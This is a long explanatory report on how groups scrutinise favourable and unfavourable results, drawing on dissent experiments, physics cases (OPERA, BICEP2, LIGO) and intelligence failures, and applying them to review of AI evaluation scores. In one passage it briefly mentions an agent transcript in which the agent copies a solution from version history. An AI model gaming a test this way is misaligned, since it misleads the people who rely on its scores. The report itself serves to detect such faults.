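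Groups struggle with hidden profiles, tasks in which the information needed to identify the best option is divided among members. In the original 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when it was divided. Groups with opposing factions chose it 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose members had been steered towards the same wrong option, although Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help.

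Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran another experiment with 135 groups of three, who had to choose among four job candidates. They formed the groups to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was already right. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when every member was wrong, and better still when one member preferred the right candidate. They did better mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. An evaluator with a mistaken theory about why a score is too high might therefore still help colleagues find the real fault.

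An assigned critic can help with hidden profiles too. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, had groups solve a mystery in which each member held a crucial clue. In some groups, they told one member to question assumptions, probe other people's reasoning and encourage them to think differently. According to Roberto (2012), these groups performed much better than the others. The mystery had a correct solution, so this experiment comes closer than the others on assigned dissent to measuring a detection rate. However, the researchers did not observe what the critics said, so the critics may have helped mainly by asking quiet colleagues what they knew. The groups with a critic also had more personal friction.

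Hidden-profile tasks provide limited evidence about false rejection. Experimenters design them so that the option people first prefer is usually wrong, so anything that makes a group reconsider is likely to help. An evaluation team doesn't know whether its first reading of a score is wrong. None of these experiments measured how often a critic talked a group out of a correct conclusion.

### Why an assigned critic might fail

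Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role as a performance. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't argue with someone who is pretending. You have a reason to think hard about your answer to a sincere critic, because a good one might change their mind, whereas an advocate will keep objecting whatever you say. This explanation fits the second experiment better than the simpler idea that people ignore a critic who doesn't believe the criticism, because the group knew that one of the advocates did believe it.

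An assigned critic may also argue badly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie write in Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* that a devil's advocate has little to gain by challenging the group hard and often doesn't. This can't explain Nemeth's results, since all the critics used the same script, but it could make assigned dissent even less effective in a real meeting, where the person who has to criticise a record score may depend on the project leader for their next assignment.

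Third, a group that has heard some criticism may feel that its conclusion has passed a test. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) offers a hint. In its experiment with online groups, those using dialectical inquiry thought they had evaluated the problem in more depth than consensus groups did, yet their decisions were no more effective. An evaluation team could likewise publish a score with more confidence after hearing a critic's objections, even if nobody had checked them.

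These explanations lead to different remedies. If critics argue weakly, a team can give them more time, information and independence. That won't help much if people discount anything said in an assigned role. And if criticism makes the team complacent, the team will need a rule that an objection counts as answered only after somebody has checked it.

### When the alternative is silence

Defenders of devil's advocacy reply that many people with doubts never voice them, and that being assigned the role gives them permission to. Nemeth's experiments couldn't test this because the sincere critic was always a script or an accomplice, and so always spoke up. In a real meeting, people might not raise any objections unless someone was assigned to.

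Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere critic who speaks up leads the team to a fault 60% of the time, and an assigned critic 30% of the time. If people with real doubts speak up in 30% of meetings, a team that relies on them will find 18% of its faults (0.3 × 0.6), while a team that assigns a critic every time will find 30%. Sincere critics would have to speak up in more than half of meetings to do better.

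It is unclear how much an assigned role protects the person who dissents. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that playing devil's advocate can threaten a person's acceptance in the group. The thesis *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes to avoid this by having an AI model present a member's objections as its own. In *A devil's advocate in every lab would drive better science* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends the role for research groups. A lab where somebody always has the role may come to treat objections as routine. Intelligence services have set up permanent devil's advocate offices.

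### Choosing a critic for a score

The experiments suggest some ways to organise a review, but these are inferences, because nobody has tested them on people who evaluate AI systems.

A team should first find out whether anyone already doubts the result. Before discussing a score, each reviewer could privately write down how likely the score is to be an artefact. If four people write 5% and the fifth writes 40%, the fifth should investigate. The leader should ask that person to explain their own doubts, without calling them the devil's advocate, because in Nemeth's second experiment a critic's sincerity no longer helped once the experimenter had assigned them that role.

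If nobody has doubts, the team could bring in someone with different knowledge, such as the engineer who maintains the harness. Sunstein and Hastie prefer this kind of arrangement to appointing an artificial dissenter. An assigned critic is a reasonable last resort, but some evidence suggests that one won't help much in a group that agrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Devil's advocacy reduced the tendency to persist with a losing choice only in groups whose members had disagreed from the start.

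The assigned critic needs the transcripts, the scoring code and permission to rerun the test. The critics in Nemeth's experiments could only argue, and people answered some of them by thinking of more arguments for their own side. A transcript in which the agent copies a solution from the version history is harder to answer that way. The hidden-profile experiments also suggest that groups often fail because facts that one member knows never reach the others. A critic with access to everything could partly fix this.

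The team should answer each objection in writing, saying what it checked and what it found. This makes it harder to treat the criticism as a formality. Devil's advocacy in the management experiments includes a similar step, when the first half of the group revises its recommendation, but no study has isolated that step's effect. Written answers could also protect sound results if the critic has to say in advance which check would settle each objection and drop the objection if that check finds no problem.

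### Dissent only after good news

None of these experiments measured the scrutiny gap, because none assigned a critic only when the news was good or compared how a critic affected welcome and unwelcome results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey varied whether people disagreed and whether they used devil's advocacy, but not whether the news was good or bad. Greitemeyer and colleagues studied people who were already losing money, which is closer to receiving a disappointing score.

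In the earlier example, reviewers catch 40% of inflating faults and 80% of deflating ones. Suppose that inflating faults occur in results that look good, that deflating faults occur in results that look bad, and that a critic catches half of the faults reviewers would otherwise miss.

| When the team uses a critic | Catch rate, inflating / deflating | Detection rate | Scrutiny gap | Average error |
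|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% / 80% | 60% | 40 points | +2 |
| For every result | 70% / 90% | 80% | 20 points | +1 |
| Only for good results | 70% / 80% | 75% | 10 points | +0.5 |

Using a critic only for good results would catch slightly fewer faults, but it would leave a smaller bias and take about half as much of the critics' time. However, any sound result that the critics persuaded the team to reject would then be a high score.

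## Case records from science

Most participants in the experiments on doubt prompts, premortems and dissent worked briefly on problems someone else had set. Scientists can spend years on a result that may make their careers. A few have let psychologists watch them react to new data, and others have left records of what they checked before announcing a result that turned out to be wrong, and of how the error was discovered. Physicists have also developed a way to check a result before anyone knows whether it is welcome.

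### Watching laboratories at work

In 1991 and 1992 the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in three molecular biology laboratories and one immunology laboratory at an American university. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed recordings of 12 weekly meetings in the three molecular biology laboratories. They compared each result with the scientists' predictions and noted how the scientists explained any mismatch.

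| | Number of results |
|---|---|
| All results | 417 |
| Agreed with the prediction | 194 |
| Contradicted the prediction | 223 |
| Contradicted it, and the scientists first blamed the method | 196 (88% of 223) |
| Contradicted it, and the scientists first reconsidered the theory | 27 (12% of 223) |
| Contradicted it, and the scientists followed it up | 154 |
| Appeared again in the follow-up | 84 |
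| Appeared again, and the scientists now offered a theoretical explanation | 51 (61% of 84) |

The scientists usually looked for an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, when a result contradicted the prediction, but typically went on to the next experiment when it agreed. Baker's *How Scientists Reason* (1994) likewise found that presenters at four meetings of an immunology laboratory reasoned more about unexpected findings than expected ones.

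The scientists had good reason to suspect their methods. They told the researchers afterwards that experiments often go wrong, and 70 of the 154 surprising results they followed up did not appear again. But methods can also go wrong when an experiment gives the predicted answer. If 5% of the 194 agreeing results were artefacts, the laboratories would have built further experiments on about ten false results. Nobody counted the errors in either group, so these records show uneven effort but don't measure the scrutiny gap. They also don't separate the effects of expectation and desire, since the scientists may have found some of the surprises exciting.

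Repetition changed the scientists' minds, and Fugelsang and colleagues found something similar in 32 students, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a red pill made patients happy. When the students had read a plausible account of how the pill worked, strong data raised their ratings by 2.03 points more than weak data did, compared with 1.27 points when the account gave the pill no direct effect. After 40 patients, the gap between these two figures was no longer statistically significant, but with so few students, some of the bias may have remained.

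Repeating a test won't expose a fault that recurs in every run. A benchmark with leaked answers, for example, will give the same high score each time. Dunbar and Klahr (2012), in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, describe a better approach, in which scientists built many controls into their experiments so that they could tell where an unexpected result came from. An evaluator could likewise include an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. If it passes any, the grader is faulty, regardless of the real agent's score.

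### Mistakes that happen to help

*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a study that accidentally came close to measuring the scrutiny gap. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification a manuscript to review. Every version described the same method, but the results and discussion supported the reviewers' own approach in some versions and undermined it in others. The manuscript contained an unintended typing mistake that mattered technically, and reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to catch it.

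These reviewers were professionals with a stake in the answer, and the error was the same whichever way the results came out. However, it was only one error, and it had not produced the result they were judging, so an evaluator who spots a misprint in an unwelcome report might still miss a faulty grader.

Published papers contain many more errors. A psychology paper usually reports a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) and a p-value. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from the other two. One article gave a p-value below 0.03 where the correct figure was 0.47. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so the mistake made a nonsignificant result appear significant.

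Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, checked 281 articles. About 18% of the statistical results were wrong, and about 15% of the articles had at least one result that changed from significant to non-significant, or the reverse, when recalculated. These errors were "often in line with researchers' expectations". This fits the idea that authors recheck results they don't like, but it doesn't show how often they catch each kind of error, because nobody knows how many they corrected before publication.

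In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used software to check 258,105 p-values from eight journals. Of the p-values reported as significant, 1.56% should have been non-significant according to the other numbers reported with them. Of those reported as non-significant, 0.97% should have been significant. Applied to the journals' totals, these rates give roughly 3,080 results wrongly reported as significant and 510 wrongly reported as non-significant.

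The size of this imbalance depends on which number was wrong. If it was always the p-value, authors reported about 5.6% of the results that should have been non-significant as significant, and only about 0.3% of those that should have been significant as non-significant. But an author may have typed 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic and still given the right p-value, so the conclusion was correct. Because about four in five results were significant, random typing errors of this kind would mostly fall on significant results.

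Nuijten and colleagues also didn't know what the papers' authors had hoped to find. They suggest that authors may fail to double-check significant results, that some may deliberately round p-values down, or that journals may mainly publish papers whose errors produce a significant finding. A journal that selected papers this way would accumulate favourable errors even if every author checked all results with equal care.

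Having a colleague check the work may not be enough. In *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014) asked authors whether at least two people had been involved in running, reporting and checking the analysis. They had predicted fewer errors in papers where this had happened, but found no such association in the 210 articles for which they had both survey answers and p-values. This is weak evidence about the detection rate, because authors may call in a colleague when an analysis is unusually complicated.

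### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, and these had come about 730 kilometres from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would cover that distance in 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, a lead of about 18 metres.

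The result, if correct, would contradict special relativity, and the team had spent months looking for a mistake. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the link between the clocks at the two sites, and its German counterpart checked the link independently. The physicists estimated the total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds. They then presented the anomaly at CERN, declined to interpret it, and asked other physicists to examine it. Some members of the team still thought the announcement was premature and kept their names off the paper.

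Critics wondered whether the long pulses of particles from CERN had blurred the timing, so CERN sent much shorter ones that autumn. OPERA recorded 20 neutrinos, which arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the critics' explanation, but the result was still wrong because the second run used the same faulty timing equipment as the first.

The team found the main fault that winter, when it rechecked that equipment. An optical fibre carrying the time signal to the detector's main clock was not fully plugged in. Less light got through, the receiver responded late, and neutrinos appeared to arrive about 73 nanoseconds early. A second fault, in the clock itself, offset about 15 nanoseconds of this error. OPERA disclosed both faults in February 2012. LVD, another detector at Gran Sasso, had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA, and a comparison of their clocks confirmed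 the timing shift. In a new run that May, four experiments measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

It is hard to say whether the original result was welcome, because most physicists expected it to be wrong, but if correct it would have been one of the great discoveries of the century. People who took the possibility of an error very seriously had checked the result for months and still missed a loose connector.

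### A signal that cosmologists had hoped for

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, measured the polarisation of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, a process called inflation. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation. On 17 March 2014 the BICEP2 team announced at a press conference at Harvard that it had found the pattern.

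The result was favourable, and the signal was surprisingly strong. A leader of the team compared it to looking for a needle in a haystack and finding a crowbar. Cosmologists describe the strength of the waves with a number called r. BICEP2 estimated it at 0.20, but data from Planck, a European satellite, had seemed to limit r to at most 0.11.

The team analysed the data for more than three years before accepting the result. It split the observations in 14 ways and subtracted one part from the other, because a real signal in the sky should cancel out while many instrument faults should not. It also compared the map with data from an older telescope, BICEP1, and a newer one, the Keck Array. These checks were good at finding faults in the telescope, and the pattern it recorded was really there.

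But dust in our own galaxy also emits polarised radiation. Dust shines more brightly at higher frequencies, so astronomers can identify it by comparing frequencies, but BICEP2 observed at only one. Planck had the best data on dust but had not yet released polarisation maps of that part of the sky, so the BICEP2 team used several dust models, one of which relied on a map taken from a slide in a Planck talk. The March paper rejected the absence of gravitational waves at 7 sigma (standard errors), or about 6 sigma after subtracting the team's preferred dust model. A 6-sigma result is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison with BICEP1, which tested dust more directly, counted against dust as the explanation at only 2.2 sigma.

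People outside the team exposed the problem. By May, Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel had argued that dust might account for the whole signal. The journal version of the paper, published in June, dropped the model based on the slide, lowered the 2.2 sigma to 1.7, and acknowledged the uncertainty about dust. In September Planck reported that dust in BICEP2's patch of sky could produce a signal about as strong as the one the team had seen. The two teams then combined their data and announced in early 2015 that no significant evidence of gravitational waves remained.

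The OPERA and BICEP2 cases don't establish that physicists ask for help with results they distrust and publicize results they like. Relativity had survived a century of tests, so OPERA had better grounds for suspicion. BICEP2 had competitors close behind it and could not simply ask for a dust map. Most importantly, both cases are famous because the results were wrong, so the comparison leaves out surprising results that held up and flattering errors that nobody has found. Two cases chosen this way can't show how much less scrutiny welcome results get, how often errors are caught, or how often correct results are rejected.

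BICEP2 shows that a surprising result can prompt a great deal of checking that still misses the right check. A reviewer who asked only whether the team had been thorough would probably have been satisfied. It would have been better to ask which explanation had been tested least against the data.

### Hiding the answer

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that measurements of the electron's charge had risen gradually for years after Robert Millikan published a value that was slightly too low. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason why it was wrong, but looked less hard when their number was close to his. Feynman gave no figures, but many physicists recognised the temptation. Blind analysis is meant to remove it by hiding the answer from physicists until they have finished checking.

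Suppose a team wants to know how many points a new model gains over an old one on a benchmark:

1. A computer draws a random number between −20 and +20, stores it where the team can't see it, and adds it to every result it displays.
2. The team writes and tests its analysis. It can also run the code on invented data for which it knows the right answer.
3. The team freezes its choices: which tasks to exclude, how to grade them and how to treat runs that time out.
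4. The computer subtracts the hidden number, and the team reports the result whatever it is.

In this example, the hidden number is −13. The team's first analysis gives a gain of 9 points, but the screen shows −4. The team then notices that its code dropped the tasks that timed out, and puts them back.

| | Calculated gain | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis | +9 | −4 |
| Timed-out tasks put back | +6 | −7 |
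| Choices frozen, hidden number removed | +6 | +6 |

A displayed −4 could stand for anything from −24 to +16, so the team can't decide when to stop checking based on whether it likes the result. If it had seen +9 straight away, it might never have noticed the missing tasks. The computer keeps the same hidden number throughout, so the team can still see that its correction changed the result by 3 points.

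That is also a weakness, because an AI developer usually wants a higher score and can see that this correction lowered it. A physicist who hopes to match an accepted value can't tell whether a correction brings the result closer to it. To hide the direction of a change, some particle physicists also multiply the result by a hidden +1 or −1. With a multiplier of −1 and an offset of +5, the screen would show −4 before the correction and −1 after it, so the displayed figure would rise as the real gain fell.

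Blinding an AI evaluation completely would be difficult, because readers can often tell from a transcript whether the agent succeeded. A team could settle its rules on a separate batch of tasks, or give reviewers transcripts from both models without saying which is which.

Blind analysis only protects the choices people make during the analysis. OPERA's physicists used it, deliberately working with out-of-date timing settings from 2006 that gave a meaningless lead of 1,048.5 nanoseconds. When the analysis was ready, they applied the correct settings, which removed 987.8 nanoseconds and left 60.7. Nobody had steered the answer towards or away from the speed of light, but blinding did not reveal the loose fibre. It would probably not have helped BICEP2 much either, since dust would have been in the map whether or not the team knew the size of the signal.

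### Wider use, and the problem of debugging

In 2015 MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should adopt blind analysis, which was already common in parts of particle physics and cosmology. They were mainly concerned that researchers tend to stop looking for errors when a result matches what they expected. Besides adding an offset, they suggested adding random noise or scrambling the data labels, so that a psychologist might analyse an experiment without knowing which group had received the treatment.

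The main practical objection to a hidden offset is that it can make an impossible figure look ordinary. People often discover bugs by noticing absurd results. If a program reports that a model passed 130% of its tasks, somebody will quickly fix it. If the old model scored 80%, a gain of 25 points is equally impossible, but an offset of −13 would display it as a plausible 12.

Teams can recover some of the error checking they lose by blinding a result. They can find many bugs by running the analysis on invented data with a known answer before using the real data. An automatic check can run on the unblinded result and warn the team only if the value is impossible. If the offset is small, a very large error will still be visible. These checks won't catch every mistake, so teams also need a rule for errors they discover after removing the offset. The simplest is to publish both the original figure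 and the corrected one, with the reason for the change.

The case for blind analysis rests mainly on this reasoning and on physicists' experience, not on trials that counted errors. Blind analysis should narrow the scrutiny gap, because people who don't know whether a result is welcome can't check it less for that reason. It may do little to raise the detection rate, and could lower it if blinding hides warning signs from the team.

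### A signal planted on purpose

LIGO, a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves directly, tested its own scientists. A few people had permission to secretly move the detectors' mirrors so that the instruments recorded what looked like a gravitational wave. Everyone else knew this might happen but not when.

In September 2010, LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, detected a strong signal. Their scientists spent about six months analyzing it, estimated that noise would produce such a signal only once in about 7,000 years, and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, at a meeting in California, the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal had been planted.

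The scientists passed a test of whether they would recognise a real wave. Its main lesson is about false rejection, because they didn't dismiss a signal that looked sound even though they had good reason to suspect a fake. But the test involved only one strong signal, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would have missed a weaker one or believed an artefact.

An AI laboratory could adapt the idea to measure its own scrutiny gap. It would secretly plant some faults that inflate evaluation results and some that deflate them, then remove all the faults before publication. If reviewers caught 8 of 20 inflating faults and 16 of 20 deflating ones, the estimated gap would be 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 12 to 68.

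### Twyman's law as a trigger

Companies that run thousands of online experiments can't investigate every result for six months. Many of their analysts rely on Twyman's law, the rule that striking figures are usually wrong, which is named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman. They use it for cases like the bug that seemed to raise Bing's revenue.

The law won't hold in every setting, but it is useful as a standing instruction to recheck surprising results. A team might decide in advance to investigate any score that differs from the forecast by more than 10 points in either direction. Without a written threshold, an evaluator can decide that a pleasing jump isn't striking enough to recheck.

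Some checks don't depend on a striking result. In a 2020 book on online experiments, Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu give the example of a test that should have divided users equally between two versions of a product. One group had 821,588 users and the other 815,482. Chance would produce even this small a difference only about twice in a million tests, so something had probably removed users from one group. An automatic check can flag this before anybody looks at revenue, and it applies equally to good and bad results.

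A surprise trigger misses errors that produce the expected number, as with Ferman and Finamor's applicants. It also doesn't specify what to check, which was the difficulty at BICEP2.

### Hiding a result or doubting it

Blind analysis and doubt prompts address different parts of the problem. Doubt prompts require people who already like a result to act as if they didn't, which depends on their willingness and imagination. Blind analysis requires neither, because the analysts don't yet know which result to favor. But it has to start before the result is known, and it doesn't suggest explanations the team has overlooked.

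Asking what is unknown is more useful for problems like dust. If the BICEP2 team had asked "What would I have checked if the signal had been weak?", it might only have rechecked its telescope. It could have focused on the missing dust maps by asking what it didn't know about the signal. The team already knew it lacked them, so the question would have helped only if somebody had the authority to delay or soften the announcement.

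An evaluation team could use both. While the score is hidden, it would settle the grading rules, list the faults that could raise or lower the result with a check for each, and run those checks. Once it knows the score, it would ask what remains untested and treat any later correction as a change to a result it has already seen.

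## Case records and trials from intelligence analysis

OPERA's physicists could repair their clock and run the experiment again, but intelligence analysts usually have to judge a single event from observations they cannot repeat, about people who may be trying to mislead them. Their agencies have required them to follow formal procedures for doubting their conclusions, mostly after disasters. Researchers only began to test those procedures properly much later.

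### The surprise attack of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973, the holiday of Yom Kippur. At about 4:30 that morning, the director of Israeli military intelligence had warned that the attack would come at 18:00. The warning came too late for an orderly call-up of the reserves.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed an assumption, which intelligence officers called "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. In the days before the war, the research branch received many warning reports, but it explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. The day before the attack, it still rated the chance of war as "low", and even "lower than low".

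Officers both wanted and expected peace, so we can't tell from this case whether the wish or the expectation kept them from looking harder. They did have ways to look. According to the commission, the director failed to use further measures that might have produced important information. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* describes one of them, a set of listening devices. Colonel Menachem Digli told the commission that he pressed for their use two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. The army first switched them on around midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the war.

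The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* objects that every government has to act on some working assumption, and that a wrong one isn't proof of dogma. That is a fair defense of the conception, but it doesn't excuse leaving the devices off, since an officer who holds a working assumption has every reason to test it when a test is available.

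### An office that argues the opposite

The commission was also troubled that a single body assessed intelligence for the whole government, and Israel responded by creating rival sources of analysis. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, reports that the army's regional commands began to produce competing analyses, and that the Mossad, the security service Shin Bet and the foreign ministry formed their own analysis departments.

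Military intelligence also set up a devil's advocate office, known as *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to Kuperwasser, who headed the research division until 2006, experienced officers whom the analysts respect write papers against the division's assessments, and the papers go straight to the director and all major decision makers. The office also writes about sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expects. Any analyst may write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department, but analysts seldom do, perhaps because the official assessment already reflects their views.

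In the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged four times the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were papers, dated 21 and 26 September, that went to decision makers in the army and the government. The other two were spoken, at an annual assessment session and at a weekly debate before the director.

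None of this changed the assessment. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the military's own inquiries, describes an entrenched belief that Hamas was deterred and a failure at every level to consider a mass invasion. Sincere dissent was no more effective. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that a sergeant who gave a warning was told it was "imaginary". Nemeth found that authentic dissenters do more than appointed ones, but that helps little if the people in charge dismiss both.

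On the night before the 2023 attack, officers again read unusual signs as a possible exercise. According to an internal inquiry quoted by Israel Hayom (2026), they then tried to find out what the signs meant but failed to get a clear picture. In 1973, by contrast, the director had neglected an available check. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy in both years, despite decades of study. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, notes that governments only partly adopted the remedies that successive reviews proposed.

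It is tempting to conclude that the office was right and its readers were foolish. But an office whose job is to disagree will also disagree when the assessment is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes in 1 month out of 100, and that the office warns before 80% of attacks but also in 20% of quiet months. Then:

P(attack | warning) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198) ≈ 0.04

A warning would raise the risk from 1% to about 4%. That is far too low to justify calling up an army, but it could justify a check that takes little effort. Finding the real figures would require a list of all the office's warnings over fifty years and their outcomes. Without that list, nobody can say what share of surprises the office catches or how often it has cast doubt on a sound assessment.

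The office's veterans judge it by a different standard. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book by three insiders, reports that they value the office for making analysts compete over what the evidence means and state the assumptions they rely on. In their view, its success "lies not in the nature of its assessment against the test of reality". They also find that the office works better when the director of military intelligence trusts its head, which suggests that an evaluation team should consider who receives a critic's objections as well as who writes them.

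### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint judgement on Iraq, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and had resumed making chemical weapons, of which it probably held up to 500 tons. After the invasion, investigators found none of the stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

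The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes how this happened. Analysts had little direct evidence, so they began with Iraq's past. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had once hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any agency suspected. The commission thought it reasonable to guess that Iraq still had weapons. But over time the guess "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have them.

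Analysts then treated reports differently depending on whether they supported the prevailing view. Nearly all the agencies' information about the mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department's collectors never vetted him properly, and CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his account fitted what they already believed. Serious doubts about him surfaced before the war but never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the United Nations.

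Analysts, however, dismissed evidence against their view. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

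There is an arithmetical reason why this can't be sound. Let W mean that Iraq has weapons and E that a search finds signs of them. Then:

P(W) = P(W | E) × P(E) + P(W | not E) × P(not E)

If finding signs of weapons would raise an analyst's probability that Iraq had them, finding nothing must lower it, because the probability before the search is an average of the two that could follow. Concealment can make an empty search nearly worthless as evidence, but it can't make it evidence for weapons. Suppose an analyst starts at 70%, and a search would find nothing 60% of the time if there were weapons and 90% of the time if there were none. An empty search should lower the analyst's probability to about 61%. If Iraq hid things so well that a search would miss real weapons 85% of the time, it would fall only to about 69%.

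The case shows the role of expectation more clearly than that of desire. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements, and analysts universally denied that it had, though people may not notice such an influence on themselves. Analysts also had a recent error to avoid repeating. In November 1990 the agencies had predicted that Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer to having one.

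Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate inquiry, said that "group think" had led the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive, PBS (2004) reported. According to Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004), the investigators concluded that CIA managers should have played devil's advocate and made analysts listen to dissenting views.

It's hard to know whether a devil's advocate would have helped. Specialists at the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau already disagreed about the tubes, sincerely and with good reasons, and the estimate recorded their dissent. The CIA also already taught analysts to doubt. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes an eleven-week classroom course for new CIA analysts that included two weeks on analysis and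 emphasized questioning key assumptions. It's unclear how many of those who worked on Iraq had taken it. No second group of analysts assessed the same reports under a stricter procedure, so the record documents the uneven scrutiny in detail but can't show how much a devil's advocate would have reduced it.

### Critics who already knew the answer

An earlier American experiment used real critics. In the mid-1970s a presidential advisory board believed the agencies' estimates understated Soviet strength. In 1976 it persuaded the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, to let outsiders examine the same secret data and write their own assessment. The outsiders became known as Team B.

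The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) explains that there were three B teams. Two dealt with technical questions, and their exchanges with government analysts were useful to both sides. The third dealt with Soviet objectives. The committee considered its outcome "predetermined" because its members came from one end of the range of opinion. It also spent much of its time criticising old estimates when it was supposed to produce new ones. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

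The critics expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235, according to the Los Angeles Times article *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, which adds that the critics also claimed, without finding any evidence, that the Soviets were developing a stealthy submarine. The CIA's own estimates were not a reliable standard either, since a 1989 review found that they had also substantially overstated the Soviet threat.

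Opinion on the exercise is still divided. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the CIA tended to underestimate the growth of Soviet programmes in the 1970s and to overestimate the threat in the 1980s, which would give the board's complaint some basis. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the critique of the agencies' methods, including the criticism that they looked at each weapons programme in isolation. The historian Giordana Pulcini points out that the exercise was one of several attempts to change the estimates.

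The Senate committee declined to judge which side was correct, and it rejected a newspaper's claim that the critics had reversed the official estimate. The exercise can't show what balanced critics would have achieved on Soviet objectives. The three teams worked in the same year under the same sponsor, so the contrast among them is some evidence that the choice of members mattered. However, technical questions are easier to settle than questions about intentions, which may explain the difference equally well.

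The lesson for an AI evaluation team is to invite a critic whose conclusion it can't predict. A critic who has publicly argued that benchmarks are worthless will probably be sincere, but will also find fault with any high score.

### Separate reviews of one compound

In 2010 the CIA traced a courier of Osama bin Laden to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Nobody had a photograph or a recording that identified bin Laden there. With the failure over Iraq in mind, officials had several groups review the evidence separately. One was a red team, assembled shortly before the raid to challenge the main analysis.

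According to later accounts by the journalists Peter Bergen and Mark Bowden, the CIA's lead analyst put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60% and said the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger. The red team's lowest figure was 40%. President Obama called it a coin flip and ordered the raid, in which US forces found bin Laden on 2 May 2011.

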